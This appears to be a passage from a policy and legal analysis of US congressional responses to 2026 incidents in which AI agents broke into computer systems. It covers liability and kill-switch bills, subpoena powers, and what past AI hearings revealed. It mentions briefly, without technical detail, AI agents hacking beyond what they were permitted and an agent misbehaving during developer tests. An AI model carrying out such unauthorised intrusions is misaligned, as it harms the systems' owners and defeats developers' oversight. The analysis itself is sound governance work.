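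| SAFE AI Act | Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R), Don Beyer (D) | Require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers | Outline published 19 November, text still to come |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Josh Hawley (R), Chris Murphy (D) | Make developers and operators liable for hacking by agents | Announced 1 October; reports conflict on whether the senators have introduced it |
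| S. 2938 | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Set up an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI | Introduced in September 2025; sponsors asked for a vote in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Set uniform national rules on audits and incident reports | Introduced 23 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Require developers to be able to shut a model down | Introduced in July |

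The Stop Rogue AI Act would require the least of developers. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would have a year to write standards for practices such as keeping tamper-proof logs and an inventory of agents. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. The bill mainly covers organisations that run agents on their own networks, so it would probably have done little about a developer's internal tests.

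The SAFE AI Act would go much further. Its outline includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). S. 2938 would have the Energy Department test advanced systems for the risk of "adverse AI incidents", which Roll Call reports range from loss of control to a significant erosion of civil liberties or healthy labour markets. The programme would therefore cover far more than hacking.

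It is less clear whether Hawley and Murphy have introduced their liability bill. Graham reported on 1 October that they had. A day later, LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote only that they planned to, and Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, used the word "announced". The most detailed account of the bill, a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes an amendment to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. "Should have known" is an easier standard to prove than the recklessness Hawley spoke of at his hearing.

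### Four explanations for the gap between hearings and laws

#### Legislators need facts first

In Levin and Bean's model of a good inquiry, staff prepare at length, which suggests that members hold hearings because they don't yet know enough to legislate. If so, bills should come after hearings, and hearings should feature the people who have the missing facts.

In 2026, the bills and plans mostly came before the hearings. Lieu and Moran introduced their kill-switch bill days after OpenAI confirmed its role in the breach, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). S. 2938 was almost ten months old when the breach happened. Hawley announced his liability plan on 29 September, the day before his hearing. No witness at that hearing worked for a frontier developer.

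The explanation works better for the details of a bill. LaCasse reports that the subcommittee asked how existing law applies to developers, and that Ohm suggested amending the hacking statute so that victims could sue over an agent's attack. If a later version of Hawley's bill includes that right to sue, the idea may have come from the hearing.

#### Legislators disagree on substance

Members of Congress can hold a hearing without settling which policy to adopt, which they would have to do to pass a bill. If this explains why they hold hearings before, or instead of, passing laws, there should be many competing proposals with incompatible provisions.

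The 2026 proposals differ most clearly on state law. In June, Obernolte and Trahan proposed blocking state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). July's FRONTIER Act is meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, as Ripon Advance reports in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Both bills contain incident reporting, so a member could support that requirement and still vote against either bill because of how it treats state laws such as California's.

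Members have also divided their efforts on liability. Besides his bill with Murphy, Hawley has one with the Democrat Dick Durbin that would classify AI systems as products, so that people could bring product-liability claims, according to the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley. Trahan has proposed another, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

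Most of these bills have sponsors from both parties, but leaders haven't scheduled votes on them, so nobody knows how many votes they would get. If disagreement were the only obstacle, there would likely be defeated bills or long fights over amendments, but these bills haven't got that far.

#### Legislators want credit without commitment

The political scientist David Mayhew argued in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) that voters reward legislators for taking positions, whether or not those positions lead to action. Members who follow that incentive will announce more than they complete and avoid votes that might anger someone.

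The SAFE AI Act's sponsors issued a press release before they had a text, and Gottheimer and Lawler shared their bill with a news outlet before introducing it. This is consistent with that explanation, but sincere sponsors do these things too. Beyer said he and his colleagues had published the outline to get comments from experts while they worked with the relevant committees, which is a sensible way to draft a complicated law.

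Hawley and Blumenthal are harder for the theory to explain. In September they pressed congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938, writing in a letter that Solender quotes that Congress "cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer." A vote would commit them publicly, and Hawley was already defying his own president. A cynic could answer that they risk little by demanding a vote that leaders are sure to refuse. How they act if a vote becomes possible would be better evidence.

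#### The executive prefers voluntary commitments

If the president opposes regulation, leaders of the president's party have little reason to spend floor time on bills the president might veto. If this explanation is right, bills will stall before leaders schedule a vote, and company promises will take their place.

On 29 September, the day before Hawley's hearing, Trump met AI executives at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to give oversight staff enough power to prevent hacking. The commitment also calls for independent audits and a board-level committee to review reports on each company's controls.

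Trump called the voluntary safety pact "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. He praised the companies' "self-policing" and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. He also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the commitment as "a start". Speaker Johnson, whose cooperation any House bill needed, took part in the meeting and told reporters that consensus on legislation was "elusive".

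This explanation fits the autumn of 2026 better than the others, since it accounts for bipartisan bills that never reached a vote. But it can't be the full explanation. President Biden's White House also relied on voluntary commitments, which it obtained from seven companies in July 2023 and eight more that September (Akin Gump, *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies*, 2023). Although Biden was much less hostile to regulation than Trump, Congress passed no general law on frontier AI during his presidency. Disagreement over what such a law should contain probably held Congress back, and could do so again under a president more open to regulation.

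### The argument that existing law is enough

Some members think Congress is right not to have passed a statute, at least for now.

At the December hearing, Burlison argued that new rules arrive too late. He also argued that Congress should first find out where existing laws fall short, as White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*.

Good evidence supports Burlison's point about speed. Speaker Johnson said in September that technological change had helped make the recommendations of the House's AI task force obsolete less than two years after it published them. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, another witness at the December hearing, gave a further example, probably unintentionally. He complained about gaps in cyber incident reporting and called for the implementation of a law on the subject that Congress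 had passed in 2022.

A broad duty, such as one to report serious incidents, should become outdated more slowly than a detailed technical rule, but it leaves the company or an agency to decide much of what it means in practice.

Chilson's argument that human decisions lay behind the incidents would hold even if Congress could write rules quickly. The law can already require people to take reasonable care over such decisions and hold them responsible when they don't, so it matters little that an AI agent carried out the break-in. Chilson pointed to Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices and lets the commission investigate how companies protect data. Ohm, who favours new legislation, partly agrees. He told the Senate that the common law is flexible enough to apply old liability principles to new situations.

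#### The difficulty of proving intent

The usual reply, which Ohm gave in September, is that the hacking statute requires an intent that perhaps nobody at the companies had. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that federal prosecutors must be ready to prove that, at the time of the access, the defendant "was aware of the facts" that made it unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, said he wouldn't consider a charge under the current statute. He also doubted that amending it would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology.

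The privacy and cybersecurity lawyer Elimu Kajunju disagrees. He thinks the first company to suffer such an incident could say it didn't know what its agents might do, but after several incidents no developer can say that.

That would make it easier to show that a company knew the risk. But it might not satisfy the statute, since knowing that agents sometimes break into systems is different from knowing that a particular agent is doing so now. Kajunju's argument describes recklessness better than intent, which is a reason to want a law like Hawley's, under which recklessness or something close to it would be enough.

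The intent problem weakens Burlison's position more than Chilson's, because Burlison's rests partly on the hacking statute. Chilson relied on a duty of reasonable care, and neither a negligence suit nor a Section 5 action requires proof that someone meant to break in.

A better reply to Chilson is that liability usually operates after the damage, and only if someone finds out who caused it. The mandatory testing and reporting that Plummer proposed would not have to wait for a lawsuit. A court might well find that OpenAI was careless in resuming its tests in July, but that prospect didn't stop OpenAI, and it gave the government no way of learning about the warning in May. Chilson did say that if current law gives developers too little reason to avoid catastrophic harm, the government could set a clearly defined duty to take reasonable steps against grave risks. Part of the disagreement is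 therefore factual, about whether the fear of lawsuits and regulators is already making developers careful enough.

### A step towards a law or a substitute for one

A hearing can be a step towards a law by helping a bill past one of the eleven stages, or it can substitute for a law by satisfying the public demand for action, which makes a law less likely. The two kinds of hearing can look identical on the day, with the same witnesses and promises to act.

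The committee holding a hearing is one clue to whether a law will follow, because a committee can normally approve only bills within its subject area. Hacking law belongs to the judiciary committees. Hawley's subcommittee deals with disaster management, and the House Oversight Committee's power to write laws mostly concerns the running of the federal government, so neither was well placed to approve the liability bill. A hearing on a bill's text, in the committee that will vote on it, is much stronger evidence of progress, as is a new draft that adopts something a witness proposed.

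Signs that a hearing had become a substitute for legislation would include leaders citing it as a reason to wait, or sponsors no longer asking for votes afterward. There is little evidence of either from September 2026. Speaker Johnson had ruled out early action more than two weeks before the hearing, so he had little need of it as an excuse. The White House commitment is a more likely substitute, because opponents of regulation could cite it.

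The new Congress will provide a better test. If Democrats take over the House committees in January, as Derek Johnson's account implies, they will control the first four stages for a House bill. If a committee approves a bill that then fails in the Senate or is vetoed, later obstacles will be the better explanation. If the new chairs keep holding hearings but never schedule a vote, the desire for credit, or disagreement among Democrats, will look more important. Lieu has already suggested a bipartisan select committee on AI to Democratic leaders, according to Solender. Select committees can usually investigate but not approve bills, so leaders would give an early sign of their intentions by deciding whether this one can do both.

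## What Congress can compel a developer to disclose

A committee can issue a subpoena to make a request legally binding, whether the request began as a senator's letter or an invitation like the one Altman declined. The courts let a committee ask a private company for almost anything relevant to a possible law. Enforcing the subpoena is harder because it usually takes votes in the committee and the full chamber, and then the cooperation of a prosecutor or a judge.

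### The steps from a letter to a court order

Committees tend to raise the pressure gradually, although nothing obliges them to take every step.

| Step | Who can take it | What a company risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Letter with questions | Any member | Criticism, and a subpoena later if the writer is a chair |
| Invitation to testify | The chair | Bad publicity, such as an empty chair on television |
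| Threat of a subpoena | The chair | Losing the chance to negotiate dates, topics and redactions |
| Subpoena | The chair alone or a committee vote, depending on the rules | Breaking a legal duty |
| Contempt vote | The committee, then the full chamber | A criminal referral or a civil suit |
| Court case | Prosecutors, or lawyers for the House or Senate | Jail and a fine, or a court order backed by further penalties |

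Few companies reach the lower rows of the table. For example, a two-year House investigation of drug prices obtained 1.5 million pages of non-public documents without a subpoena, according to *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress* (Rapallo, 2026).

The threat of a subpoena works only if the chair can carry it out. Committees traditionally debated and voted on each subpoena. After Republicans took over the House in 1995, they let the chair of the Oversight Committee issue subpoenas alone, and Dan Burton later issued more than 1,000 that way as chair. The practice spread to other House committees and some Senate ones. In the last Congress, the rules of the Senate Homeland Security Committee gave its chair this power, whereas the Senate Agriculture Committee requires the ranking member's agreement or a vote. Hawley chairs only a subcommittee of Homeland Security, so he may need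 the support of the full committee's chair, Rand Paul, or of enough colleagues to win a vote.

### The constitutional power and its limits

The Constitution does not mention a power to investigate, but the courts infer one from the power to make laws. In the leading case, *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Senate was investigating why Attorney General Harry Daugherty had failed to prosecute corruption. It subpoenaed his brother Mally, a private businessman who ran a bank in Ohio, and sent an officer to arrest him when he ignored the subpoenas. The Supreme Court upheld the arrest. It reasoned that legislators need information to write good laws and that people often won't volunteer it, so the power to legislate includes a power to compel testimony. The Court returned to this reasoning in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), warning that without information Congress would be "shooting in the dark" (Holland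 & Knight, 2026).

*Watkins v. United States* (1957) limits which questions a congressional committee can compel a witness to answer. John Watkins, a labour organiser, told the House Un-American Activities Committee about his own past but refused to name people who he believed had left the Communist movement. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction for contempt because the committee had never made clear what it was investigating. Watkins therefore couldn't judge whether its questions were pertinent, and the contempt statute punishes only a refusal to answer pertinent questions. The Court added that Congress may not expose people's private affairs for the sake of exposure.

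Two years later, *Barenblatt v. United States* (1959) showed that those limits leave Congress considerable room to investigate. By five votes to four, the Court upheld the conviction of Lloyd Barenblatt, a former college teacher who had refused to tell the same committee whether he had been a Communist, citing the First Amendment's protection of speech and association. This time the subject of the inquiry was clear, and the majority gave more weight to the government's interest than to his. The Court wrote that Congress may inquire into any national interest on which it might legislate "or decide upon due investigation not to legislate", so a committee chair doesn't need to have a bill in mind. Garvey (2021), a Congressional Research Service lawyer, quoted that passage in testimony to a House subcommittee.

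In *Mazars*, House committees had subpoenaed President Trump's financial records from his accountants and banks. The Supreme Court repeated that every congressional subpoena needs a valid legislative purpose. It must concern a subject on which Congress could pass a law, and Congress can't use it to conduct a prosecution. The Court then set a stricter four-part test because the records belonged to a sitting president. That test protects the balance between Congress and the presidency, so an AI company couldn't rely on it.

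### A subpoena for test logs

If a Senate committee subpoenaed the logs of OpenAI's July tests and staff messages about the warning sign in May, the demand would almost certainly have a valid legislative purpose. Congress can regulate AI developers under its power over interstate commerce, and members have already proposed bills on testing and incident reports. The logs would show how well the company's monitoring worked, and the messages would show what staff did about the warning. Congress could use both to decide whether a law should require better monitoring.

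After the hospital company Steward Health Care went bankrupt, a Senate committee subpoenaed its chief executive, Ralph de la Torre. In *Ralph de la Torre, M.D. v. Bill Cassidy, M.D.* (2026), Judge Millett wrote for the appeals court that the committee had a legitimate reason to ask the person in charge what had gone wrong. She drew on the Supreme Court's decision in *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), under which judges ask only whether an inquiry can fairly fall within the committee's area. They do not examine members' motives, and the inquiry need not have a predictable result.

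OpenAI would have better arguments about who issued the subpoena and how broad it was. It could argue that a software company's internal tests fall outside the jurisdiction of a subcommittee on disaster management. The full Homeland Security Committee could largely avoid that objection by issuing the subpoena itself. A demand for every document about safety since the company's founding would also be easier to challenge than one for the July logs, because much of that material would be unrelated to the break-in. The committee could fix that problem by narrowing its request.

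Hostile remarks by senators would do little to help OpenAI challenge a subpoena. Hawley could repeatedly call the company reckless and still issue a valid subpoena, as long as it concerned a subject on which Congress could legislate. A subpoena whose stated purpose was to prove that Altman had committed a crime would be much easier to challenge.

A company usually can't sue the committee to settle these questions in advance. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members from lawsuits over their legislative work, which includes issuing subpoenas and voting for contempt. Millett noted that a court may still hear a challenge to a subpoena that had no legitimate legislative purpose from the outset. Otherwise, the company must either comply, or refuse and then defend its refusal.

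### Ways to enforce a subpoena

Without some means of enforcement, a subpoena would be "a formalized request rather than a constitutionally based demand for information", according to the Congressional Research Service, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Enforcing Compliance with Congressional Subpoenas*. Congress still uses two means of enforcement and has abandoned a third.

#### Criminal referral

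Defying a valid subpoena is a misdemeanour punishable by a fine and one to twelve months in jail. If the committee and then the full House or Senate vote for contempt, the case goes to the US Attorney for the District of Columbia. The statute directs the US Attorney to take it to a grand jury, but the Justice Department maintains that it can decline. In 2022 it declined to prosecute Mark Meadows and Dan Scavino, two former White House aides whom the House had held in contempt. Floor votes for contempt are rare, and Rapallo cites a count of 23 between 1980 and 2022.

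Even a successful prosecution is slow. A House committee subpoenaed Peter Navarro, a former Trump adviser, in February 2022. A jury convicted him 19 months later, and the appeals court upheld the conviction only on 21 July 2026. As Just Security's *The Scope of Executive Privilege* explains, the court held that Navarro's mistaken belief that executive privilege excused him was no defence. *Congressional subpoenas* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, draws a warning for companies from the ruling, which is that silence is risky because courts may later consider whether a recipient raised its objections and engaged with the committee.

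The outcome also depends on who runs the Justice Department. The House referred Steve Bannon, another Trump adviser, for prosecution in October 2021, and a jury convicted him the following July. In 2026 the Trump administration asked a judge to dismiss the case, but the judge refused in August because the government had not explained why (Kalmbacher, 2026, *Judge declines DOJ's 'conclusory' request to dismiss Steve Bannon's contempt conviction*). Bannon and Navarro both went to jail, but neither testified to the committee. A criminal case punishes a refusal and may deter the next one, but it does not necessarily produce any information.

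#### Civil suit

To get the information itself, the Senate can bring a civil suit under a 1978 statute, asking the federal district court in Washington to order compliance with a subpoena. Anyone who defies the order is in contempt of court, and the judge can fine or jail them until they comply. The statute excludes most disputes with federal officials over government privileges, but it covers private companies and their executives. The full Senate normally has to authorise the suit, but the Justice Department does not have to approve it.

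The House has no equivalent statute. Its committees can sue if a five-member leadership group approves, but they must rely on more general legal grounds. Most recent House suits have been against the executive branch. A House committee that wanted OpenAI's logs could therefore also have to argue that the court should hear its case.

#### Arrest by Congress

The House and Senate can also arrest people and hold them until they comply, as the Senate tried to do with Mally Daugherty. Neither chamber has used this power, known as inherent contempt, since the 1930s. It remains lawful in principle, but few committee chairs would want to have the head of a large company arrested.

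### Two executives who refused

The Senate has recently tried both of its working methods of compelling disclosure against private companies. Carl Ferrer was the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising site that Senate investigators suspected of helping sex traffickers. De la Torre was running Steward when his dispute with the Senate began, and left the role later.

| | Backpage | Steward Health |
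|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | 1 October 2015, replacing a broader one from July | 25 July 2024 |
| Hearing the executive missed | 19 November 2015 | 12 September 2024 |
| Senate vote | 17 March 2016, 96–0, for a civil suit | 25 September 2024, unanimous, for a criminal referral |
| Result | Court order on 5 August 2016 | No reported prosecution as of August 2026 |
| What the committee obtained | More than a million pages of documents | No testimony |

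#### Backpage

Ferrer argued that the subpoena was too broad and that the First Amendment protected a publisher's decisions about advertisements. The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations rejected his objections, and the Senate authorised its first civil enforcement suit in more than 20 years. Less than five months after the Senate vote, and about ten months after the October subpoena, the district judge ordered Ferrer to comply. The appeals court and the Supreme Court declined to pause the order during his appeal.

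The subcommittee published its findings in January 2017. Ferrer attended the hearing that month but invoked the Fifth Amendment, so the investigators relied on the documents. In May the appeals court dismissed his appeal as moot because the investigation was over, and it vacated the lower court's rulings. The case shows that the method works but gives a future committee no binding precedent.

#### Steward Health

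De la Torre's lawyers asked to postpone his testimony, arguing that senators had already decided he was guilty of a crime. The committee replied that he could appear and invoke the Fifth Amendment question by question, but he did not appear. The committee then approved civil and criminal resolutions, but the Senate appears to have voted only on the criminal one.

On 30 September 2024 de la Torre sued the committee and 20 senators. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the case a year later in *Dr. Ralph de la Torre, M.D. v. Bill Cassidy, M.D* (2025). The appeals court affirmed the dismissal on 31 July 2026 and called his arguments "wholly meritless". It did not decide whether he was guilty of contempt, and he can still raise a constitutional defence if prosecutors charge him.

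Prosecutors had apparently not charged the former Steward CEO with contempt by August 2026. That month the committee's chair, Bill Cassidy, and its ranking member, Bernie Sanders, asked the Justice Department what had become of the referral (Mukherjee, 2026, *Cassidy, Sanders press DOJ on former Steward CEO's contempt referral*). Prosecutors normally have five years to bring such a charge, so they may still bring one.

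Refusing still did de la Torre some harm. In his complaint, he blamed the senators for his resignation as chief executive and for "immense harm" to his reputation. He had reason to exaggerate this harm in a lawsuit, and Steward's collapse would have damaged his reputation anyway.

#### Documents or testimony

The Backpage investigation seems the better model for an AI investigation because it sought and won documents, which are likely to matter more than testimony after an AI incident. Test logs and messages written at the time are better evidence of what staff knew than an executive's memory months later. The committee investigating de la Torre wanted his testimony. A civil suit might have forced him to attend the hearing, but he could still have refused to answer.

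### What a company can withhold

#### The Fifth Amendment

The Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination protects individual witnesses, but the Supreme Court has held since 1906 that corporations do not have it. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court ruled that an employee who holds company records must hand them over even if the records incriminate the employee. Altman could decline to say why OpenAI resumed testing, but neither he nor the company could use the privilege to withhold its logs.

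A committee can also override an individual's privilege against self-incrimination. If two-thirds of its members agree, it can ask a court to grant immunity, after which prosecutors can't use the testimony against the witness. This can jeopardize a later prosecution. Congress gave Oliver North immunity during the Iran–Contra inquiry in 1987, and an appeals court later set aside his convictions because his testimony might have influenced the trial.

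A witness who invokes the Fifth Amendment privilege must still attend. On 29 July 2026 the former health official Anthony Fauci invoked it more than 100 times before the Senate Homeland Security Committee. Eight days later the committee referred him to the Justice Department for prosecution, according to *The Risky Fifth* (2026), the law firm Crowell's advice to clients. A referral is only a request, and in *Quinn v. United States* (1955) the Supreme Court overturned the labour leader Thomas Quinn's conviction because he had properly invoked the privilege. But Quinn had lost his job by then, and executives can also suffer for invoking the privilege even if the courts uphold their right to do so.

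#### Conversations with lawyers

Committees have long maintained that they need not respect attorney–client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential in court. In their view, Congress must honour constitutional rights, but this privilege comes from judge-made law, so a chair may choose whether to accept it. In practice, chairs often accept it, especially when a company lists each document it is withholding and gives a reason.

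Congressional committees now have a weaker claim to material covered by privileges such as attorney-client privilege. The Supreme Court said in *Mazars* that recipients of congressional subpoenas keep these privileges, but the remark was not necessary to the decision, so it did not bind lower courts. *DC Circuit Undercuts Congress's Subpoena Power* (Loeb, Manners-Weber and Mather, 2026) argues that the Navarro ruling gives the remark more weight. All three advise companies under congressional investigation, and a committee's lawyers would read the ruling more narrowly. Navarro's case concerned executive privilege, so the issue remains open for companies.

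Even if Congress fully recognized attorney-client privilege, it would protect a developer's communications with its lawyers but not the underlying facts. After a break-in, a company may ask its lawyers to run the internal investigation so that their interviews and conclusions stay confidential. Emailing an existing computer log to those lawyers does not make the log privileged. The company also has to raise the privilege in time. The judge in the Backpage case found that Ferrer had waived it by waiting too long, although the appeals court later vacated that ruling along with the others.

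#### Trade secrets

Trade secrecy is not a recognised ground for defying a congressional subpoena, even though AI developers guard their training methods and test logs may reveal how a model works. In *Exxon v. FTC* (1978), oil companies tried to restrict the Federal Trade Commission from passing their confidential records to Congress. The appeals court said judges must presume that committees will handle such material responsibly.

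A company has little recourse if that presumption turns out to be wrong. The Speech or Debate Clause prevents it from suing a senator for revealing a secret at a hearing, although people who distribute the material more widely may not have the same protection. The company can only ask for safeguards in advance, such as redactions, a closed session or letting staff read a document without keeping a copy.

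Committees have good reasons to let OpenAI withhold the model itself and instructions for repeating an attack. They don't need either to find out why managers resumed testing, and a leak could help criminals. OpenAI would have a weaker case for removing staff names, dates and warnings merely because they were embarrassing.

A committee could also subpoena METR or Redwood Research for any copies they still hold of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. A confidentiality agreement with OpenAI would probably not excuse them from complying. But developers might then share less with external evaluators, which would make future incidents harder to investigate. Asking the developer first would avoid much of that damage.

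### False statements and the oath

Anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement in a committee's investigation faces up to five years in prison, whether in a letter, a staff briefing or a hearing. In 2018 Michael Cohen, Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty to lying in a written statement to two congressional committees.

The statute covers inquiries conducted under the authority of a committee or another congressional body, so it may not cover a false reply to a letter that members send on their own, as the House Democrats apparently did in August 2026. Hawley wrote as the chair of a subcommittee conducting an inquiry, so a false answer to him would carry more legal risk.

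Testifying under oath adds the possibility of a perjury charge. Perjury carries the same five-year maximum sentence as an unsworn false statement and is often harder to prove, so the oath makes less legal difference than its formality suggests. It mainly makes it harder for witnesses to claim that they were speaking loosely.

A company that has received only a letter from a committee can lawfully decline to hand over its logs, but destroying them to keep them from the committee's investigation can be obstruction, a crime that also carries a maximum of five years in prison.

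Honest witnesses face some risk too. Crowell notes that in July 2026 the House Judiciary Committee based a criminal referral on one passage from an hours-long deposition of the former special prosecutor Jack Smith. An executive's lawyers may reasonably prefer written answers, which they can check line by line, to live questioning.

### What the minority party can do

Members of the minority party can almost never compel a witness in practice, but Rapallo shows that they have more options than the usual account suggests. Any member of a House committee can propose a subpoena during a hearing. If a majority votes for it, the chair must sign it, even after voting against it. This is harder in the Senate because no general rule lets members propose a subpoena at a hearing, and chairs set the agenda for the business meetings where committees vote.

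On 5 June 2025, at a House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform hearing on the government's use of AI, acting ranking Democrat Stephen Lynch moved to subpoena Elon Musk about his work for the Trump administration, including the reported use of government data in AI software. *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the hearing transcript, shows that the motion narrowly failed.

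Nancy Mace, who was chairing, suspended the session. A Republican then moved to table Lynch's motion, which would defeat it without debate. Mace declared the Republicans had won a voice vote, and Lynch demanded a recorded one. Mace said the clerk needed time to prepare. The Democrats accused her of waiting for absent Republicans, and Jasmine Crockett said only six had been in the room when Lynch made his motion. After a delay of about 15 minutes, the committee tabled the motion by 21 votes to 19, and Mace swore in the scheduled witnesses.

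All 19 Democrats who voted opposed tabling, so they would probably have won an immediate vote. But the Republicans could still have blocked the subpoena by walking out, because House rules require a majority of the committee to be present to authorise one, and 19 members were fewer than half. Surprise and good attendance can help a minority, but a determined majority can usually stop a subpoena.

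The minority party is more likely to get a subpoena when some members of the majority agree with it or would find it embarrassing to vote no. In 2009 Republicans wanted records on favourable loans that the mortgage lender Countrywide had given to public officials. The Democratic chair of the Oversight Committee, who had reportedly received two Countrywide loans himself, agreed to a subpoena after two Democrats sided with the Republicans. In July 2025 a House subcommittee voted 8–2 for a Democrat's motion to subpoena the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, over the chair's opposition.

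The minority can also use a 1928 law that lets five members of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, or seven of the House Oversight Committee, demand information from a federal agency. They could request records the agency holds about a developer, but could not demand files from the developer itself. This power is unreliable. In 2023 the House majority changed its rules to require the chair's signature on such requests, and one dispute under the law lasted seven years without a final Supreme Court ruling.

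#### What a new majority changes

If Democrats take over the House committees in January 2027, they will be able to issue many of these subpoenas without Republican votes. In 2018, Elijah Cummings, then the top Democrat on the Oversight Committee, could not get records on migrant children whom the government had separated from their families. He became chair the next year, subpoenaed the records and obtained them.

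A new majority would still have trouble with enforcement. A criminal referral would go to Trump's Justice Department, which might not want to prosecute the head of an AI company that the president supports. The House could sue instead, but the Senate's civil enforcement statute doesn't cover it. House subpoenas also expire with each two-year Congress, so a company that expects the House to change hands again has a reason to delay. A chair who issues a subpoena in January has much more time to enforce it than one who first spends a year exchanging letters.

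### After an executive declines

Altman's refusal was lawful and has so far brought him only some bad publicity. Hawley could remove the excuse of short notice by inviting him again with several weeks to prepare. If Altman declined a second time, Hawley could seek a subpoena. Most of his Republican colleagues on the subcommittee seemed reluctant to press the industry, but the majority is probably narrow enough for Hawley and the Democrats to outvote them if the rules allow a vote. The full committee might be less willing to approve a subpoena.

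A subpoena would require Altman to attend, but he could still refuse to give answers that might incriminate him. Hawley could instead subpoena OpenAI for the internal messages he requested in September. The company could not invoke the Fifth Amendment, and the length of notice would matter much less. If it refused and the Senate moved as quickly as it did against Backpage, a judge could order it to comply about ten months after the subpoena. The Senate would first have to vote to sue one of the country's best-known companies, and Hawley would need far more support for that than he needed to hold a hearing.

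## Whether hearings bring out new information

The case for hearings as a way to find things out depends on four premises: the developer knows something the public doesn't, a witness who knows it comes to the hearing, members' questions bring it out, and somebody then uses the record for a bill, a report or a further inquiry. If any of these fails, the hearing will mostly repeat what people could already read.

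No witness at the September 2026 hearing worked for a frontier developer, and METR's president mostly restated findings that were five weeks old. Three earlier AI hearings are a fairer test because people who worked or had worked at the companies agreed to testify.

The premise that developers know about incidents before outsiders do is the easiest to defend. OpenAI's staff saw an agent misbehaving in May 2026, about three months before the company told anyone outside. But developers may also not know about their own incidents. If a committee had questioned Anthropic's executives in June 2026, before the company reviewed its old tests, they could truthfully have said that they knew of no intrusions.

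### Sam Altman, May 2023

Altman first testified to Congress on 16 May 2023, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Richard Blumenthal chaired, with Josh Hawley as ranking member. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor who often criticises the industry.

Altman recommended safety standards, independent audits and a new agency to license the most capable models. This made headlines because chief executives rarely ask the government to license their products. But the recommendations were opinions about policy, and senators learned nothing from them about how OpenAI's models behaved or how the company tested them.

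The closest Altman came to revealing something new was saying that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. A month earlier, he had told an audience at MIT that training wouldn't begin for some time, so the hearing added only the six-month timeframe. He also told Senator John Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI, which the press had already reported. OpenAI's website later said he had a small indirect interest through an investment fund run by the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. Altman may have been thinking only of shares in his own name, but no senator asked him about indirect holdings.

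Marcus helped the senators get a fuller answer from Altman. He pointed out that Altman had talked about jobs when asked about his worst fear, and Altman then said he feared that the industry would do significant harm to the world. Marcus also complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew what data the company had used to train GPT-4. Altman, who was sitting at the same table, presumably knew, but the hearing ended without an answer.

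### The former insiders, September 2024

On 17 September 2024, the same subcommittee heard from four people who had left or lost positions at AI companies. Helen Toner had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, and William Saunders had been a researcher there until early 2024. David Evan Harris had worked at Meta. Margaret Mitchell, by then at Hugging Face, had left Google more than three years earlier.

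Saunders supplied the most important new fact of the three hearings. He testified that for long periods, gaps in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass the company's access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Others had already criticised OpenAI's security, but this was a specific claim from someone who had worked there. A company has little reason to volunteer such a fact, and an outside expert could not have known it.

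Much of the rest of the testimony was opinion. Saunders thought that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, might be only three years away. Several witnesses argued for outside testing and legal protection for whistleblowers. Their complaints about secrecy were already largely public. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed an open letter on the subject (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

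The subcommittee didn't publish documents confirming Saunders' claim, and no current OpenAI employee testified about it. The record therefore shows that a credible former employee made a serious allegation under oath, but not how long the gaps lasted or when OpenAI closed them.

#### The whistleblower bill

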